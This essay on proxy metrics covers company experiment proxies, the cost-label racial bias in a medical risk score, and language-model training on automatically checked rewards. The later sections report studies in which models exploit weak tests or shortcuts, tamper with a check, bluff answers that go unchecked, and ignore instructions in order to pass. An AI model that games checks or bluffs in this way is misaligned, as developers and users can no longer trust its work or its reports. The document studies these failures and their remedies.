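proxy score = (detections − mistakes) ÷ experiments with a significant long-term effect

An experiment counts as a detection if the proxy and the long-term north star metric both changed significantly in the same direction, and as a mistake if they both changed significantly but in opposite directions.

The team tested its proxy on more than 500 experiments from the following six months. The proxy changed significantly 8.5 times as often as early daily active users did. It also changed significantly in 72% of the experiments where the long-term north star did, compared with about 40% for early daily active users. It never moved significantly in the opposite direction to the north star. The researchers had seen such reversals in other analyses, but in fewer than 1% of experiments.

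Google did not publish the percentages behind the figure of 8.5, but we can estimate their range. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone makes any metric significant in about 5% of experiments, and the proxy cannot be significant in more than 100%. Early daily active users were therefore probably significant in 5% to 12% of experiments, and the proxy in at least 40%. A proxy that is significant so often will coincide with many long-term effects anyway, which makes the 72% less impressive.

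The agreement in direction is better evidence, since an unrelated proxy would have been wrong about half the time. But a reversal can only show up in an experiment with a significant long-term effect. If 5% to 12% of the experiments also had one, that leaves about 25 to 60. Finding no reversals in 60 experiments is compatible with a true reversal rate of up to 5%, and finding none in 25 is compatible with a rate of up to 11%.

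In most experiments, the effect on the long-term north star is unclear. Zito and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 simulated experiments. The proxy changed significantly in 409 of them, and in 296 of those the north star showed no significant change. A team that launches based on the proxy will usually lack a clear long-term result. In the real experiments without a clear long-term result, choosing by the proxy still increased daily active users on average. The researchers conclude that insisting on a clear north star result for every launch is probably too cautious.

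They also advise companies to try other remedies before using a proxy. Running a larger or longer experiment, or counting only the users whom the change affects, can make the north star metric sensitive enough that no proxy is needed.

### Holdback groups

The best check they found is a *holdback*, a group of users who do not receive the launched changes. Comparing this group with everyone else after several months shows the launches' combined effect on the north star metric. Suppose each of 50 launches raises daily active users by a tenth of a standard error, which is too little for any single experiment to detect. If the effects add up, a holdback comparison of the same size would show a difference of five standard errors. It would detect accumulated small losses equally well.

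Holdbacks at Google showed that some launches slightly worsened the north star metric, despite the proxy's good record. Google also recalculates the weights in its proxies every five or six months, because the kinds of changes teams try can shift over time.

Some metrics correlated with the north star but were too narrow to include in the proxy. Google's teams built these metrics directly into their machine-learning systems, which led to several launches that improved the long-term user experience. A metric has to be more reliable when a system optimises it directly than when it is used to judge experiments, because the system may raise it in ways that no past experiment tried. The holdback matters more in that case because it does not depend on the past correlation.

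### Choosing a metric for its noise

Past experiments can also mislead a company about which proxy is best. A metric can look good merely because it shares random error with the goal, as the Netflix simulations showed.

Chou and colleagues correct this with cross-validation, a more thorough version of splitting each test's users into two groups. They divide the users into, say, ten parts, use nine to decide which version of the product wins, and measure the winner's effect on the goal in the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, then average the results. Chance variation in the nine parts does not affect the tenth, so noise shared by the proxy and the goal does not make the proxy look better than it is.

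The estimate is too low because each decision uses fewer users than the company would really have. At the default settings of the researchers' simulation, the shortfall is about 23% with the users divided into two parts and about 3.5% with ten. This error is much less dangerous than the original one because it affects good and bad proxies alike and rarely changes their ranking.

They applied the method to 123 past tests of changes meant to increase engagement, such as new recommendation algorithms. Netflix had been launching whichever version produced the largest significant gain in an established proxy. One alternative was to do the same with a new proxy. Another was to launch the version with the largest gain in the new proxy if either proxy showed a significant gain. Without cross-validation, the either-proxy rule looked far better than relying on the new proxy alone. With cross-validation,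 the two rules were about equal, probably because noise had inflated the old proxy's apparent performance more than the new one's.

The either-proxy rule would have increased the total gain in the north star by an estimated 33% over the existing rule, and Netflix adopted it. The evidence is only suggestive, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09. The 33% is also a comparison between two ways of using proxies. It shows how much a company can gain by choosing its proxies carefully, but not that proxies do better than the north star.

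### Blending the proxy with the north star

Companies often have both measurements at the end of a test and must decide which to trust. Netflix's Winston Chou, who led the work on decision rules, has since proposed using both. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, combines them in a weighted average:

blended result = a × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on the north star)

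The company estimates the best value of a from past experiments. This value is higher when the true effects on the proxy closely track those on the north star, and when the threshold for launching is stricter. It falls towards zero as experiments get larger.

Chou applied this to 15 Netflix tests, with plays as the goal and clicks as the proxy. Clicks changed significantly in about 60% of the versions tested and plays in about 25%. The best weights depended heavily on the size of the test.

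| Users in each group | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million (typical) | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | about 10% | about 90% |

Even at 25 million users, a rule based on clicks alone had a higher expected return than one based on plays alone. The weights apply to effects of different sizes, so a weight of 10% still gives clicks considerable influence if they usually change much more than plays.

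Larger tests do not make a proxy safe to use alone. Suppose a change has no effect on the north star. A rule based on the north star would wrongly launch it 5% of the time, however large the test. A rule based on the proxy would launch it more often, because the change may still affect the proxy, and larger tests detect that effect more often. With the settings of Chou's simulation and a correlation of 0.8 between true effects on the two metrics, the proxy rule would launch 28% of such changes with 1,000 users per group and 45% with 20,000. The blended rule's error rate falls towards 5% as the test grows.

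The blend had the highest expected return at every size of test, but the model partly guarantees this. Relying on one metric is equivalent to a blend with a weight of 0 or 1, so within the model the best blend can never do worse than a single metric. The Netflix figures are also projections from 15 tests, not a record of what happened after the company changed its rule.

### North stars that are themselves proxies

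All these studies measure fidelity to a metric that the company chose. Daily active users can rise because a product has become more useful or more compulsive. Retention is probably closer to what subscribers want, since they can cancel, but people also keep paying for things they regret. A change that makes a product slightly more compulsive could raise both the proxy and the north star and then pass the holdback test, and these methods would not identify it as a mistake. The long-term result at Google also covers only the fourth week of an experiment, so it would miss effects that take months to appear.

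The evidence comes from the companies. Three of the four researchers on the Google study work at Google, and everyone on the two Netflix papers works at Netflix. The companies have a commercial reason to get the answer right for their own metrics, and they published some unflattering results, such as the launches that holdbacks caught. But outsiders cannot examine the data or check whether users were better off.

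### A risk score that predicted cost

Outside researchers did get such access to a widely used medical algorithm. Many American hospitals and insurers offer extra help to patients with complex health needs, including specially trained nurses and more primary care appointments. Because this is expensive, they use software to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, they apply such software to about 200 million people a year.

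In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the leading products, used at a large teaching hospital. They had the inputs, predictions and later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme. The software prompted doctors to consider it for patients in the rest of the top 45%.

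The software's *label*, the outcome it learned to predict, was the cost of a patient's care in the following year, not illness. Cost was an attractive label because insurance claims record it for every patient in the same unit, and sicker people usually cost more. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* describes past spending as a common benchmark for medical need. The programme was also partly meant to save money, so the choice was not unreasonable.

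The score predicted cost well for both groups, but it understated how ill Black patients were relative to white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes and more severe kidney disease than white patients with the same score.

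This happens because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Leaving race out of the inputs, as the manufacturer had done, could not solve this, and neither could predicting cost more accurately, because a perfect prediction would reproduce the difference in spending.

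Cost and health were strongly correlated across all patients, so cost looked like a good measure of health on average. The errors were concentrated among people who received less care than they needed, and someone who knew about that difference in care could have predicted the direction of the errors. The manufacturer and the industry relied on testing how accurately algorithms predicted cost, which could not detect these errors. A review by the Society of Actuaries had used this test to compare the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one.

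### Changing only the label

To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new programs with the same patients, inputs and method. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table covers the 3% of patients each program ranked highest, and the middle columns give their share of the total for all patients.

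| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The programs differ only moderately by the usual measures. The patients selected by the program trained on illness account for 12.1% of costs, compared with 16.5% for the program trained on total cost, and it is almost as good at identifying patients with avoidable costs. But it nearly doubles the proportion of Black patients in the group that would get help.

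These results make it hard to blame the need for an evaluable objective as such. Avoidable cost comes from the same claims as total cost and is just as easy to check, yet using it closes more than half of the gap between the other two programs. It is also closer to the purpose of the care programme, which mainly works by preventing emergencies and increases spending on primary care. The hospital's records also contained patients' chronic conditions. The designers could have chosen a more faithful label that they could still evaluate, but they used a convenient one.

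The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy for illness. People who seldom see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed, so the records may understate how ill they are, just as their costs do. The blood tests and blood pressure readings support the main finding, but they exist only for patients who were tested.

Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black. Picking those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9%.

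The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The company and the researchers then changed only the label, to combine predicted cost with predicted health. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

### Since 2019

According to the AI Incident Database, New York's regulators responded to the study by calling on Optum, the company responsible for the score, to stop using the score or provide evidence against the findings. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests AEquity, a method for finding such problems earlier, on the same choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. It reports that 1,024 records, 3% of those available, were enough to identify the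 least biased label. A hospital could therefore compare labels before building a full system, but it would find a better label only if it had thought to include one in the comparison.

The original team also released an artificial dataset that imitates the real patients, and researchers are still finding new problems in it. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, converted the commercial score into a prediction of how many chronic conditions each patient would have. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, and the true average was 1.36. But the predictions were 0.78 conditions too low for the sickest third of patients and too high for the healthier ones, and these errors cancelled out.

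The score underestimated Black patients' needs for two reasons. Black patients were more likely to be in the sickest group (49% compared with 33% of white patients), where the score was too low for everyone. Within that group, the score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients'. Correcting the score for very sick people in general would therefore reduce the gap but not remove it.

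The researchers then trained two otherwise identical models, one on cost and one on the number of conditions. Training on conditions narrowed the racial gap by 0.47 conditions, leaving a gap of 0.13. It also removed a difference between women and men that a check on race alone would have missed. The cost model's predictions for women were too high by 0.73 conditions compared with its predictions for men. These figures come from artificial records, so the gaps may differ in size among real patients. Modenesi and colleagues point out that no audit can detect bias in the outcome it uses as its standard. Their audit worked because the data included a better outcome than cost.

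### From who is ill to who would benefit

Even a perfect prediction of illness may select the wrong patients, because the hospital wants to find the patients the programme would help. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems avoid the harder problem of predicting who would benefit by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. *New healthcare payment models* (2025) gives one reason to doubt that risk scores are enough to choose patients. It found that the scores Medicare uses to adjust payments performed well in aggregate, but at every level of risk, most patients had no hospital stays and a small minority had most of them.

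Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, report that programmes for people on Medicaid, the public insurance for low-income Americans, still typically choose patients by predicted cost or hospital use. The researchers tested an alternative in Washington State. Some clinics continued to rank high-risk patients by their chance of an emergency visit or hospital stay, while others ranked them by how much the programme was likely to reduce that chance.

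Only about a fifth of the patients in the top third by risk were also in the top third by benefit. Ranking by risk favoured people with many long-standing illnesses, while ranking by benefit favoured people with newer diagnoses and problems that somebody could fix, such as an insurer's refusal to pay for a drug or a recent loss of access to food. A label based on the number of chronic conditions would probably have missed many of this second group, even though it was clearly better than a label based on cost.

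Clinics that ranked by benefit had 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months, about half the number expected. The reduction was similar for Black, Hispanic and white patients. This is a large effect for a programme that reached only 31% of the patients. It should be read with caution because the clinics were not assigned at random, and all but one of the researchers work for Waymark, which ran the programme and may profit from the algorithm.

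Among the 31% of patients whom the programme reached, the estimated reduction was 208 visits per 1,000 patient-months, which accounts for only about 64 of the 92 visits avoided. The rest would have to come from patients who never took part. This suggests that the clinics differed in some other way, although the margins of error are wide enough for chance to explain the gap.

Benefit is closer to the intended goal than either cost or illness, but much harder to check. A hospital can compare a predicted cost with the actual bill a year later, but it cannot check a predicted benefit this way because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme. It would need to randomise which patients enter the programme, or at least which ranking each clinic uses, to find out whether its predictions were right.

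## Language models trained on rewards a program can check

Developers of language models use a method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* to train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check in a fraction of a second, such as sums. Unlike a hospital, which cannot directly check how much a patient gained from a care programme, they do not depend on old records, so their main difficulty is whether the check measures what they want.

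Training usually starts with a model that has already learned to write by imitating text. The developers give it a problem, such as writing a short program, and it makes several attempts, say eight. A checking program then compares each attempt with an answer key or, for code, runs *unit tests*, which check whether the code produces the expected results for given inputs. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and three of the eight attempts pass. The average is 0.375, so each passing attempt is 0.625 above average and each failing one is 0.375 below. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

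The model's reward depends only on whether the program it writes passes the check. A program that passes gets the same reward whether it is elegant and correct or clumsy, or even wrong and passing by chance.

### Why developers look for checkable tasks

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that how easily people can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a computer can check many at once, the result of the check correlates closely with quality, and solutions are easy to rank. Four of these concern evaluability, but the correlation with quality concerns fidelity. A fast check that ignores half of what matters would therefore do badly on Wei's list. In practice, though, a developer can see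 at once whether a check is fast but needs a separate study to find out whether it tracks quality.

Wei's main evidence is that most popular benchmarks are easy to check and AI has solved most of them. But he notes that a benchmark that was hard to check would be unlikely to become popular. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about tasks for which nobody has built a benchmark.

For some problems, the check measures the goal itself. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size, the sort of problem that Google's AlphaEvolve tackles by generating and testing candidate solutions. A computer can measure the outer hexagon, so no proxy is needed. Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or thorough tests in advance, which doesn't change the goal.

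Andrej Karpathy gives a similar account in *Verifiability*. An AI can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward. He expects AI to improve quickly at such tasks, possibly beyond top experts, and to lag behind at creative and strategic work. He lists mathematics, code and the time people spend watching videos as verifiable. A computer can measure viewing time perfectly, but few viewers would name it as their goal.

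In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) advises making tasks verifiable whenever possible, and chose most of the book's own tasks partly because a program could check them. Choosing tasks this way does not necessarily corrupt them, since a model trained on mathematics may become genuinely good at mathematics. The harm may instead be that developers neglect tasks that are harder to check, as drug companies ran fewer trials for cancers that killed patients more slowly.

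Verma also warns that a verifiable reward isn't necessarily safe. The gap between the check and the goal is small for mathematics with exact answers, but large for rewards based on how a model searches the web or fills in online forms. One of Verma's models was rewarded for how many words its answers shared with reference answers. It began making needless searches, and its performance collapsed.

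### Passing the tests and doing the job

Software is the best place to compare an automatic check with the judgement of people who would use the result. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made this comparison in an August 2025 *Research Update*, using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests, and its code passed all the tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

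Researchers at METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none that a project could have used without changes. Eleven had failed the tests anyway. Of the four that had passed, all included too few tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not perform its main function correctly. METR estimated that fixing these four would take a person an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

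Poor documentation and formatting were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed, so in this small sample the tests indicated whether code worked but little else about its quality. METR's reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. METR also cautions that both projects have unusually strict standards and that a better-designed agent might have done better.

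In March 2026 METR published a larger study in which real maintainers judged the code. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems on which a model passes if its change to the code satisfies the tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, of which 265 had passed. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know which changes were written by AI and which by people.

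The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR scaled the models' results by that rate. A model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate (standard error 2.7), and maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, while others broke another part of the software or did not fix the problem. The comparison favoured the models in one respect, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

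METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after feedback. METR also expects that better instructions could fix many of the faults. The maintainers worked without some of their usual automatic tools. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is now more than a year old, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

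If training on tests made models neglect everything else, we might expect the gap between test scores and acceptance to grow. Test scores did rise faster, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. This is weak evidence for a growing gap. Claude 4.5 Sonnet also improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, which shows that qualities the tests do not measure can improve too.

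The maintainers' judgement is closer to the goal but noisy, since they rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had accepted. A developer comparing two versions of a model might still pick the better one more often by running thousands of tests than by getting a few dozen reviews. In the gain formula, the tests would have a lower ρ and a higher r. But anyone who used the test scores to predict how much work a model could take over would expect far too much.

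### When training on a flawed check does harm

METR's studies measure what tests miss, but not how training on those tests affects a model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examines this by training pairs of identical small models to write short programs. Both models in a pair trained on the same 250 problems, but one was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a newer set of about 105 per problem. Zhang registered the main questions and thresholds in advance, which ruled out choosing a convenient analysis later.

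The weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 percentage points. But when tested on new problems with the larger set of tests, the model trained on weak tests did only 0.2 points worse. Zhang could rule out an average loss of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the weak tests but failed the larger set. About 48% were actually wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the larger set.

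The wrong programs did little damage because training did not make them more common. The models had made the same kinds of mistake before training, and training with weak tests did not correct them. A wrong program that passed earned the same reward as a right one, so the reward did not favour the wrong one. Two other families of small models gave similar results, and errors did not increase in either when Zhang doubled the length of training, although the evidence was convincing for only one family.

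But training improved the models by only 1.6 to 2.9 points on new problems, so an undetected loss of 0.75 points would be a substantial share of the gain. Zhang makes no claims about larger models, longer training or harder tasks. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues added consistent errors to a check, with results ranging from slower progress to complete collapse. Random errors are less dangerous because they tend to average out.

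Zhang could also predict where the weak tests would reward wrong programs. Before training, Zhang ran both sets of tests on 16 of the untrained model's solutions to each problem. The problems where the two sets disagreed most were largely the ones where wrong programs later earned rewards (a correlation of 0.80). Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 problems would have removed about half of the unearned rewards. Measuring how accurate a check is can therefore take little effort, at least when a better check is available for comparison.

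Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out the conditions under which the result is much worse. Let p be the share of a model's answers that the check accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the check never rejects a correct answer, then:

share of answers that are correct = p × (1 − q)

Training raises p, the share of answers that pass the check. If q, the share of passing answers that are wrong, stays the same, the share of correct answers rises too. But if p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 20% to 60%, the reward increases by more than half while the share of correct answers falls from 40% to 32%.

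Two mechanisms can make q grow. The first reinforces itself, because training favours wrong answers more as they make up a larger share of the accepted answers. The second depends on how the model learns, since an adjustment that makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones may make accepted wrong answers even more likely. This second mechanism can also slow the growth of errors.

In simulations, the results depended strongly on the starting value of q. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness rose throughout training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. Whether this kind of check is useful, and for how long, can therefore depend on the model being trained.

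Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model on a task where the check looked at only part of each answer and the prompt contained a shortcut that satisfied it. They had first trained the model on examples of both correct answers and the shortcut. By the end, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

The researchers designed this task to produce the failure, so it does not show how often the failure happens in practice. But the contrast with Zhang's result suggests that a flawed check is more dangerous when a single shortcut works on every problem, as it did here, because a model that learns the shortcut once can use it everywhere. Zhang's wrong programs were more varied, and on the problem that produced the most of them, all 55 were different.

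Developers could not count on noticing such a failure from the training record. If the record contains only the answers and the check's marks, 1,000 accepted answers look the same whether all are correct or 400 are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of such a record can reliably tell these cases apart, however much data the record contains. Developers need another source of information about which answers are correct. Christiano worried about what happens when every such source has itself become a target.

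### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Some checks can confirm one answer but not the opposite one. For example, a failed test can prove that a program has a bug, but passing a set of tests does not prove that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied what a model learns when developers reward both answers but can confirm only one.

Suppose a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input that makes the program fail, and it earns r if a test confirms this. If it answers "correct", it earns b without any check. On a program that works, "correct" is the right answer. On a buggy program it is a bluff, and it always pays. If an honest attempt to demonstrate the bug succeeds with probability p, the attempt earns p × r on average. Training should therefore favour honesty when:

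p × r ÷ b > 1

If p is 0.7 and b is 1, a reward of 1.2 for a confirmed bug makes an honest attempt worth 0.84, so bluffing earns a higher reward. Raising the reward for a confirmed bug to 2 makes an honest attempt worth 1.4, which is more than bluffing earns.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven set-ups covering logic puzzles, two models that judged code, and school mathematics with "I don't know" as the safe answer. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model almost always bluffing (or, in mathematics, almost always claiming not to know), but most runs with a ratio well below 1 did. The researchers left out tests that would have exposed the buggy programs, to imitate bugs that real tests miss.

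Just below the threshold of 1, a model sometimes recovered, because practice improved its honest attempts until they earned more reward than bluffing. The researchers compared this with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, five of the models trained with the real check stayed honest or became honest again, two collapsed and two ended in between. All nine trained with the lottery collapsed. Accurate feedback on the part a program can check therefore gives some protection on the rest.

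Raising the reward for confirmed bugs enough to discourage bluffing can also teach a model to find fault with correct programs. At a ratio of 2, the two code models recognised correct programs about as often as before training. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74%.

The researchers tested whether the models had lost the ability to tell the two cases apart by fitting a simple classifier to one model's internal activity before training and applying it again afterwards. On the logic puzzles, the classifier still separated the two kinds well, even in models that now gave nearly all of them the same answer. Training seems to have changed the models' answers more than their ability to tell the puzzles apart.

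This error is systematic in that someone who knew the payoffs and the model's success rate could have predicted its direction before training. The remedy depends on the task. In the logic puzzles, either answer could come with a proof, and models rewarded only for valid proofs stayed at least 90% honest. Unit tests, however, can't prove that a program works.

### Adding what the check leaves out

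Developers who gave up automatic checks would still need some reward, usually from a model trained to predict human preferences or from a language model acting as a judge. Verma argues that these are easier to exploit, because flattery doesn't work on a program that runs tests, while a learned reward is an approximation with errors that training can exploit. OpenAI's experiments with reward models, where results improved and then got worse, fit this argument. AI judges also tend to favour their own output and are affected by the order in which answers appear, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026). But Verma's comparison assumes that the check closely matches what developers want, and a poor check may be no harder to exploit than a poor judge.

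Judges can also work from a *rubric*, a list of specific criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a language model assesses each criterion and a program combines the results into one reward. This extends training to tasks such as medical advice, where there may be no single right answer, but it makes the reward depend heavily on the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that models exploited rubrics in practice, according to a measure of quality that wasn't used in training. One likely reason is that many criteria, such as whether an answer is well organised, are generic and recur across prompts, so a trick that satisfies one of them works on almost any prompt, like the shortcut in Moya's experiment.

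*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) combines a rubric with an automatic check, weighted nine to one in favour of the rubric. The check covers only some of the data, but the paper credits it with limiting exploitation of the rubric, so it protects the broader judgement without replacing it.

Another way to supply what a check omits is to show the model examples of good work. In July 2026 Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a second model to distinguish the first model's output from the examples, which people had written for most of the tasks. The reward was:

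reward = check (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) × estimated probability that the output is one of the examples

The reward is the test result, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, multiplied by the estimated probability that a human wrote the repair. A repair with a probability of 0.7 therefore earns 0.7 if it passes and nothing if it fails. Multiplying avoids the problem Murray and colleagues raised about the vasopressin study, where many small rewards could add up to outweigh a death.

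Models trained on the tests alone learned to fix bugs by rewriting whole programs, despite instructions not to. Training with the added reward raised the share of bugs fixed from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the tests alone, and kept the changes about as small as those people make. In story writing, a language model provided the check by comparing each story with a human one. After training on that comparison alone, more than half the models' stories had an ominous tone, while only 10% of the human stories did. Training on the combined reward produced stories that won slightly fewer comparisons but were more varied.

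Damani and colleagues also used an arithmetic task with a check that the model could tamper with. Under ordinary training, the model exploited this flaw in more than 96% of attempts. With examples added, this fell to 1%, and the share of problems the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%. The examples helped even though another AI model had written them and a tenth of them used the exploit. But the method needs thousands of examples, and resemblance to them is another proxy. If people usually do a task badly, the method will reward some of their faults.

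A more direct remedy is to audit some of the answers the check has accepted. Moya and colleagues tried this on the task where only 2.2% of answers had ended up correct. When they audited every accepted answer and used the results to correct the training, 97.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter of them achieved 95.2%. A quarter may have been enough because there was one main shortcut to detect. The audits were also always right, whereas maintainers in METR's study rejected a third of acceptable human work. Real audits would probably have to cover more answers to have the same effect. Like Google's holdback groups, audits test the proxy against something closer to the goal.

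### Does skill carry over to unchecked work?

The most important reply to these worries is that a model may not need a check for every task. If practice on mathematics and code teaches it to plan, notice mistakes and follow instructions, it may also get better at work that no program can mark. Karpathy is less confident, and writes that unverifiable tasks must depend on such generalisation or on weaker methods such as imitation.

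The Remote Labor Index gives some evidence from work where passing an automatic test is not enough. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. About a year later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times as high.

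That improvement is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the worry, that models improve only at what a program can check. But it may not have come from verifiable rewards, because developers also train models on demonstrations and human preferences, and some may have trained on projects like those in the index. The score may also exaggerate how suddenly the models improved, because it counts only results that reach a professional standard. If an agent's work improved steadily from poor to nearly acceptable, its score would have stayed close to zero the whole time, then risen quickly once the work met the standard.

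Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are less optimistic in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A widening gap is compatible with the rise in the index. Suppose scores on checkable tasks had risen from 40% to 95% over the same period. The gap would have widened from 37.5 to about 54 percentage points, even though the score on freelance projects had multiplied. It would then have to shrink if freelance scores kept rising, because scores on the checkable tasks would have almost no room left to rise.

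For someone deciding what to train on, the cause of the gap matters more than its size. Models could do worse on open-ended work because it is harder, because developers put less effort into it, or because training on checkable tasks makes models worse at what the checks don't measure. Only the last would mean that choosing an evaluable objective had damaged the intended goal. A developer could test for it by giving one of two copies of a model extra training on checkable tasks, then asking people to judge both copies' work on the same freelance projects without knowing which copy produced it.
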